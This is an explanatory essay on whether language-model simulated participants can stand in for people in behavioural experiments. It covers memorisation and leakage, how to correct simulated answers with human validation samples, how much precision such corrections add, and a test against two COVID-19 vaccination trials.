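In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that only models are this sensitive to wording. A good test should also include a change that does affect people's answers, such as a higher price for green power. Otherwise, a model that ignored every change would get a perfect score.

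The unpublished experiment shows how much rewording affects the model when it could not have memorized the result. Researchers would use the formula above to calculate the error in the change for each experiment, then subtract the unpublished experiment's error from the famous one's. Suppose rewording a famous default experiment cuts the model's default effect from 34 to 10 points, while people's stays at 4. The error is −24 points. If the same kind of rewording cuts the model's effect in an unpublished experiment from 20 to 12 points and again leaves people's unchanged, the error is −8 points. Memorization of the famous experiment could explain the 16-point difference. Researchers would need several experiments of each kind, because any two also differ in topic and in how strongly they suggest an answer.

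## When can simulated subjects stand in for people?

Simulated participants can replace people only if their answers would lead a researcher to the same conclusion. For a new experiment, nobody can know this without asking at least some people. Once a researcher has human answers, simulated ones can make the estimate more precise, though so far the gains have been small.

### The conditions for replacing people

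*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out the conditions under which economists can rely on a model's output. A test of how well a model predicts something is valid only if there is no leakage between the training data and the test. Otherwise the model may do well on the test but badly on cases it has not seen.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve this. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of the descriptions word for word. When they told it to use nothing from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

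Researchers can better judge whether a model can stand in for people if they choose the test questions at random. Suppose a researcher writes 500 default questions by varying the product, price and wording, then gives a random 50 to both people and the model. The model's average error on those 50 is a fair estimate of its error on the other 450, even if it has memorised some of them, because memorised questions are as likely to be chosen as any others. But the estimate applies only to those 500 questions, not to kinds of default that the researcher left out.

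If the aim is to estimate a treatment effect, ruling out leakage is not enough, because the model's errors may differ between conditions:

error in the treatment effect = (error under opt-out) − (error under opt-in)

The error in a simulated treatment effect is the error under opt-out minus the error under opt-in, where each error is the simulated share minus the human share. A model that is 20 points too high in both conditions therefore gets the effect exactly right. A model that is 5 points too high under opt-out and 5 points too low under opt-in gets the effect wrong by 10 points, even though it is much more accurate about each condition. In the organ donation task, Peng and colleagues' digital twins were about 27 points too high under opt-out and 3 points too low under opt-in, so the simulated treatment effect was about 30 points too large.

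High accuracy therefore does little to prevent wrong estimates. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe to use in every analysis only if it makes no errors. An imperfect model can still give the right answer in a particular analysis, but researchers need human data to check whether it has.

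### Why success on earlier experiments is not enough

Many researchers first check that a model reproduces some published experiments, then use it for a related new one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that this approach can be useful for exploration but cannot guarantee a valid estimate. Even if the model has not memorised the published experiments, its errors may differ between experiments.

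The two default tasks show that correcting a simulated effect by the error found on another task can make it much less accurate. The twins' effect was about 17 points too small on green energy. If a researcher had added 17 points to their organ donation effect to compensate, the estimate would have risen from 34 points to 51, when the effect among people was about 4.

When a model passes checks on old material, people may also assume that it generalises as a person would. A taxi driver who always takes the correct turn presumably knows the city. But Ludwig and colleagues describe a model trained on New York taxi routes that predicted the next turn very accurately, even though the street map implied by its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan. Similarly, a model could predict the results of many ordinary default experiments without learning why people keep defaults, and then fail when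 the reason matters.

Repeating a simulation cannot replace comparing its results with people's answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey on plant-based meat that Steffen Jahn and co-authors ran in three weekly waves, with both human and simulated respondents. The study had 11,648 observations and covered 123 variables. The researchers generated simulated respondents with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini in three ways and measured how often the results stayed consistent between waves.

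| Respondents | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Simulated, all from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulated one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulated from a varied set of personas | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best simulated samples were about as consistent as the human ones, but nearly all the simulated samples had an average agreement with people below 0.50. A company that gets the same answer from three runs of its simulation has therefore learned almost nothing about whether its customers agree.

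The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and exaggerated differences between demographic groups. Errors that differ between groups also distort comparisons of those groups, so a researcher could conclude that a default works on Democrats but not on Republicans when it works equally well on both.

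The polling firm Verasight found a pattern that looks like an effect of exposure. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Party affiliation could also explain the pattern, because it almost determines whether a person approves of Trump but is much less informative about most other questions.

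### The debate over replacing people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulation in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite GPT-4's accurate predictions for 70 survey experiments and a project that interviewed 1,052 Americans, then put each transcript into a prompt to simulate that person. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

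Anthis and colleagues identify five problems with simulated subjects. Simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are skewed toward what the user seems to want, may come from processes unlike human thought, and may be wrong in unfamiliar contexts. They believe researchers can solve all five, and note that most studies have used only a few of the known ways to improve accuracy. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false lead.

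Many sceptics also accept this use. Researchers at Prolific tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans and concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but cannot replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it too would lose business if simulation replaced them.

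The main disagreement is about whether a simulation can provide the final result. In an ordinary experiment, random assignment ensures that a difference between two groups of people is due to the treatment or to chance. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* argues that this guarantee disappears when predictions replace people's responses. The result then depends on assuming that the predictions capture everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome. This assumption is demanding for defaults, because a model might capture the recommendation a default implies but not the effort of changing it. It would then miss the effect of a longer opt-out form.

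Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from older models, so better models will weaken it, but they will not restore that guarantee. If a model accurately predicted a long series of randomly chosen new experiments, researchers could reasonably rely on it for the next one of the same kind when a mistake would do little harm. Changing a country's organ donation law on that basis would be much riskier.

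Researchers can also combine simulated and human answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulation an unreliable replacement for people but show how to use it as extra information in a randomised experiment. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) have the same aim in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*.

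### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

The simplest way to combine them uses a validation sample, which consists of human answers collected for the same study to measure and correct the model's error. The researcher simulates everyone in this sample, along with many extra people who have not answered the question. For each condition,

corrected average = average simulated answer of the extra participants + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the validation sample

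To see why this works, let Y be a human answer, S the simulated answer for the same person and E the average over the whole population. The expected result is

E[S] + E[Y − S] = E[Y]

The validation sample measures the model's average error. Subtracting that error from the average simulated answer leaves the human average, so the model doesn't need to be accurate.

Here is an invented example that resembles the organ donation results.

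| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the validation sample | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Simulated versions of those people | 52% | 90% | 38 points |
| Extra simulated participants | 54% | 88% | 34 points |
| Corrected estimate | 57% | 61% | 4 points |

Under opt-out, the corrected estimate is 88 + (63 − 90), or 61%. Under opt-in, it is 54 + (55 − 52), or 57%. The correction removes the model's exaggerated default effect and adjusts for chance differences in who was sampled. In the opt-out condition, the simulated versions of the people in the validation sample agreed slightly more often than the extra participants did, which suggests that the sample included slightly too many willing donors.

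The researcher must correct each condition separately. Across both conditions, people average 12 points lower than their simulated versions. Subtracting 12 points from both simulated averages would give 42% and 76%, leaving the treatment effect unchanged at 34 points.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The people in the validation sample and the extra simulated participants represent the same population, or the researcher knows how to weight them so that they do.
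- Chance decides who is in each condition.
- The model, prompt and settings are the same for everyone the researcher simulates.
- The model has not been trained on the answers in the validation sample.

The last assumption is much weaker than a ban on all leakage. A model could have learned the 2003 organ donation result and repeated it in every simulation, and the correction would still remove the resulting error, because that error would also appear in the validation sample. But if the model had learned the answers of the people in that sample, it would look more accurate for them than it is for everyone else, and the correction would be too small.

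This approach also makes it harder to search for a convenient result. When Ludwig and colleagues used five models and nine prompts to classify financial headlines, the estimated relationship between good or bad news and share prices varied in size, and sometimes in direction, across combinations of model and prompt. Without correction, a researcher could try many combinations and report the one they liked. After correction, every combination estimates the same human quantity, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

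### How much precision do simulated answers add?

The simple correction can make an estimate less precise than the human answers alone, because poor simulated answers add noise. A better version gives them a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = average human answer + λ × (average simulated answer of the extra participants − average simulated answer in the validation sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. If there is no limit on the number of extra participants, their average has no sampling error. With n people in the validation sample, the variance of the estimate is then

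(σY² − 2λrσYσS + λ²σS²) / n

where σY and σS are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers in that condition, and r is the correlation between them. The best weight is λ = rσY/σS, which reduces the variance to

σY²(1 − r²) / n

With human answers alone, the variance is σY²/n. Adding simulation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − r², so n people with simulation give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people without it.

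| Correlation (r) | What 1,000 human answers are worth | Reduction in the width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1,099 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 56% |

The twins in Peng and colleagues' study had an average correlation of about 0.2 with their human counterparts. If that figure held within each condition, an unlimited number of twins would add the equivalent of 42 people to a sample of 1,000. With the simple correction and equal standard deviations, the same twins would reduce the effective sample from 1,000 people to 625. In the invented example, a weight of 0.2 in both conditions would give an estimated treatment effect of 7.2 points, close to the 8 points found in the human sample.

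The number of extra twins is limited too, because each needs a real person's earlier answers. If n people answer the question and N others have only twins, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r²N/(n + N), where r is the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own. With 1,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.2, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,020 people without twins. Running the same twin repeatedly can make its average answer more stable, but it doesn't increase N.

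The precision gained by adding twins can differ considerably between two questions in the same study. For organ donation, the twins' answers matched people's 58% of the time. Together with the shares of each group who agreed to donate, this implies a correlation of about 0.09, so 1,000 people plus twins would give the precision of about 1,008 people alone. For green energy, the match was 69%. If half of each group chose the green supplier, the correlation would be about 0.38, and 1,000 people plus twins would give the precision of about 1,170. The twins got the default effect wrong in both tasks, but this gain does not depend on their getting it right.

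The correlation must be measured across people within a condition. The *Nature* paper's high correlations measure whether GPT-4 predicted larger effects for the treatments that had larger effects. Putting a correlation of 0.85 into the formula would wrongly suggest that 1,000 people were worth about 3,600. A model could predict the average in every condition perfectly by giving everyone in that condition the same probability of saying yes. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with the effects across studies, but they would add no precision because they would not distinguish one person from another. Pooling the two conditions of an experiment can also exaggerate the correlation, because both people and simulated subjects may say yes more often under opt-out.

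In their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka say that correlations above 0.3 reduce variance modestly and those above 0.7 reduce it by a large amount. Their software chooses a separate weight for each condition, which helps when a model simulates one condition better than the other. It can also use simulations of the same extra person in both conditions, which would be difficult with real people. This reduces noise when the number of extra participants is limited.

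The guide gives an example with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people buys 1,000 answers and gives a standard error of 0.0595. Using 970 people and 7,500 extra simulated participants reduces the standard error by 28%, to 0.0431. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the data themselves, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and outcomes. At a correlation of 0.2, the same division of the budget would reduce the standard error by less than 1%.

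Gains in real studies have been closer to the lower end. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, combined with 100,000 simulated ones, were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two social surveys, the largest gain was 14%. Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a limit. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman notes that human behaviour is noisy, so no model can predict it perfectly. If people answer the same question differently a week later, even knowing all their earlier answers would leave much of the variation unexplained.

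### A test in two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested both replacement and correction on real behaviour. They used GPT-4o and four open models to simulate the participants in two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Administrative records show which of the real participants got vaccinated. The researchers also trained the open models further on related studies, on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial's own participants, or on both.

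In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. After training on related studies, the four open models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on the pilot sample brought the estimates much closer, but the models were mostly copying the pilot, including its chance errors. The payment's effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone estimated 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, predicting no effect was at least as accurate as using the models.

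The correction worked somewhat better with the Swedish questionnaire, which asked about attitudes to vaccines. Models trained on the pilot could use these answers to predict who would get vaccinated. Combining their predictions with the outcomes of 1,657 people improved precision by up to 15%, as much as adding about 250 participants would have. But a logistic regression using just four attitude questions came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain in every condition. Researchers with useful information about participants may therefore not need a language model to use it.

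A model's accuracy in predicting individuals was again a poor guide to its accuracy in predicting the treatment effect. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point effect changes the average squared error of individual predictions by only about 0.002, so the model that best predicts individuals could still miss the effect entirely.

The Swedish trial appears in the public training data of OLMo 2, one of the open models, but OLMo 2 did not reproduce its results. GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points, closer to the published figure than to the 4.7 points in the test sample. It may have recalled the published figure, but a single close estimate could easily be luck.

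### How to test a new choice format

Suppose an energy company wants to know whether simulated participants can predict how customers would respond to a new kind of default, in which an app enrols them in green power unless they decline within a week. A good test would have six steps.

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the population, the outcome, the model version, the prompt and the largest acceptable error. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the prompt until the simulation matches.
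2. Probe recall by asking the model about similar experiments and hiding details that it could not guess.
3. Write a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the choice, with the same suppliers, prices and information. The familiar version could use the published green energy format and the unfamiliar one the app. Each needs an opt-in and an opt-out condition, and at least one further version should include a change that ought to affect people, such as a higher price.
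4. Randomly assign people to the versions and conditions. With 200 people in each condition, the margin of error for a default effect is about 10 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people.
5. Simulate the same people in the same conditions, along with extra participants from the same population. Balance the order of the options, and check whether the model infers other differences between the conditions from the prompt.
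6. Compare the direction, size and spread of the human and simulated results separately for each version.

These comparisons can give different answers, which a single accuracy score would not show. In the green energy task, the twins' default effect was in the right direction but less than a third the size of the human effect. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers should also compare standard deviations and full distributions, because a model can get the average right while giving everyone nearly the same answer. For yes-or-no answers, reporting how well the simulation tells people apart within each condition is more useful.

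If people respond similarly to the familiar version and the app, but the model is accurate only for the familiar version, familiarity is a plausible explanation for the difference. The researchers would then need to test more pairs of familiar and unfamiliar choices to rule out a cause peculiar to this app.

### Which uses need which steps?

| Use | Recall probe | Familiar and unfamiliar versions | Human answers |
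|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting a study | Optional | Not needed | In the main study that follows |
| Ranking interventions | Needed | Needed for some interventions | For a random selection, then for the highest-ranked ones |
| Estimating one effect | Optional | Not needed | In every condition of that experiment |
| Claiming that a model can simulate a type of choice | Needed | Needed | For a random sample of such choices |

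Piloting needs the least evidence that simulated subjects respond like people, because the researcher will still run the study on people. Simulated participants can reveal confusing instructions or questions in the wrong order. Hullman also suggests using language models to generate data under different assumptions, so that researchers can check whether their planned analysis would still work. But simulated effects are often too large, so researchers should not use them to decide how many people to recruit.

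Using a simulation to decide which ideas are worth testing is riskier. In the replication project where GPT-4 reproduced up to 81% of main effects, simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work. At those rates, a simulation would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. Only about one in ten of the selected ideas would work, which is no better than choosing at random. This is close to a worst case, since some models did better and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

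Exaggerated effects can still rank interventions usefully, but exposure during training could distort the order. A model that has learned a great deal about defaults and little about some newer intervention might rank the default first because it is well known. The recall probe helps identify such cases, and the researcher can check the order against human answers for a random selection of the interventions before testing the most promising ones on people.

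To estimate one effect, a researcher needs human answers in every condition and should use the weighted correction. The recall probe is optional here because the correction removes the model's average error, whether it comes from memory, wording or anything else. The simulation may not be worth the trouble, however. At a correlation of 0.2 and $5 per answer, a researcher with 1,000 human answers could get as much improvement from 42 more people, for $210, as from the simulation.
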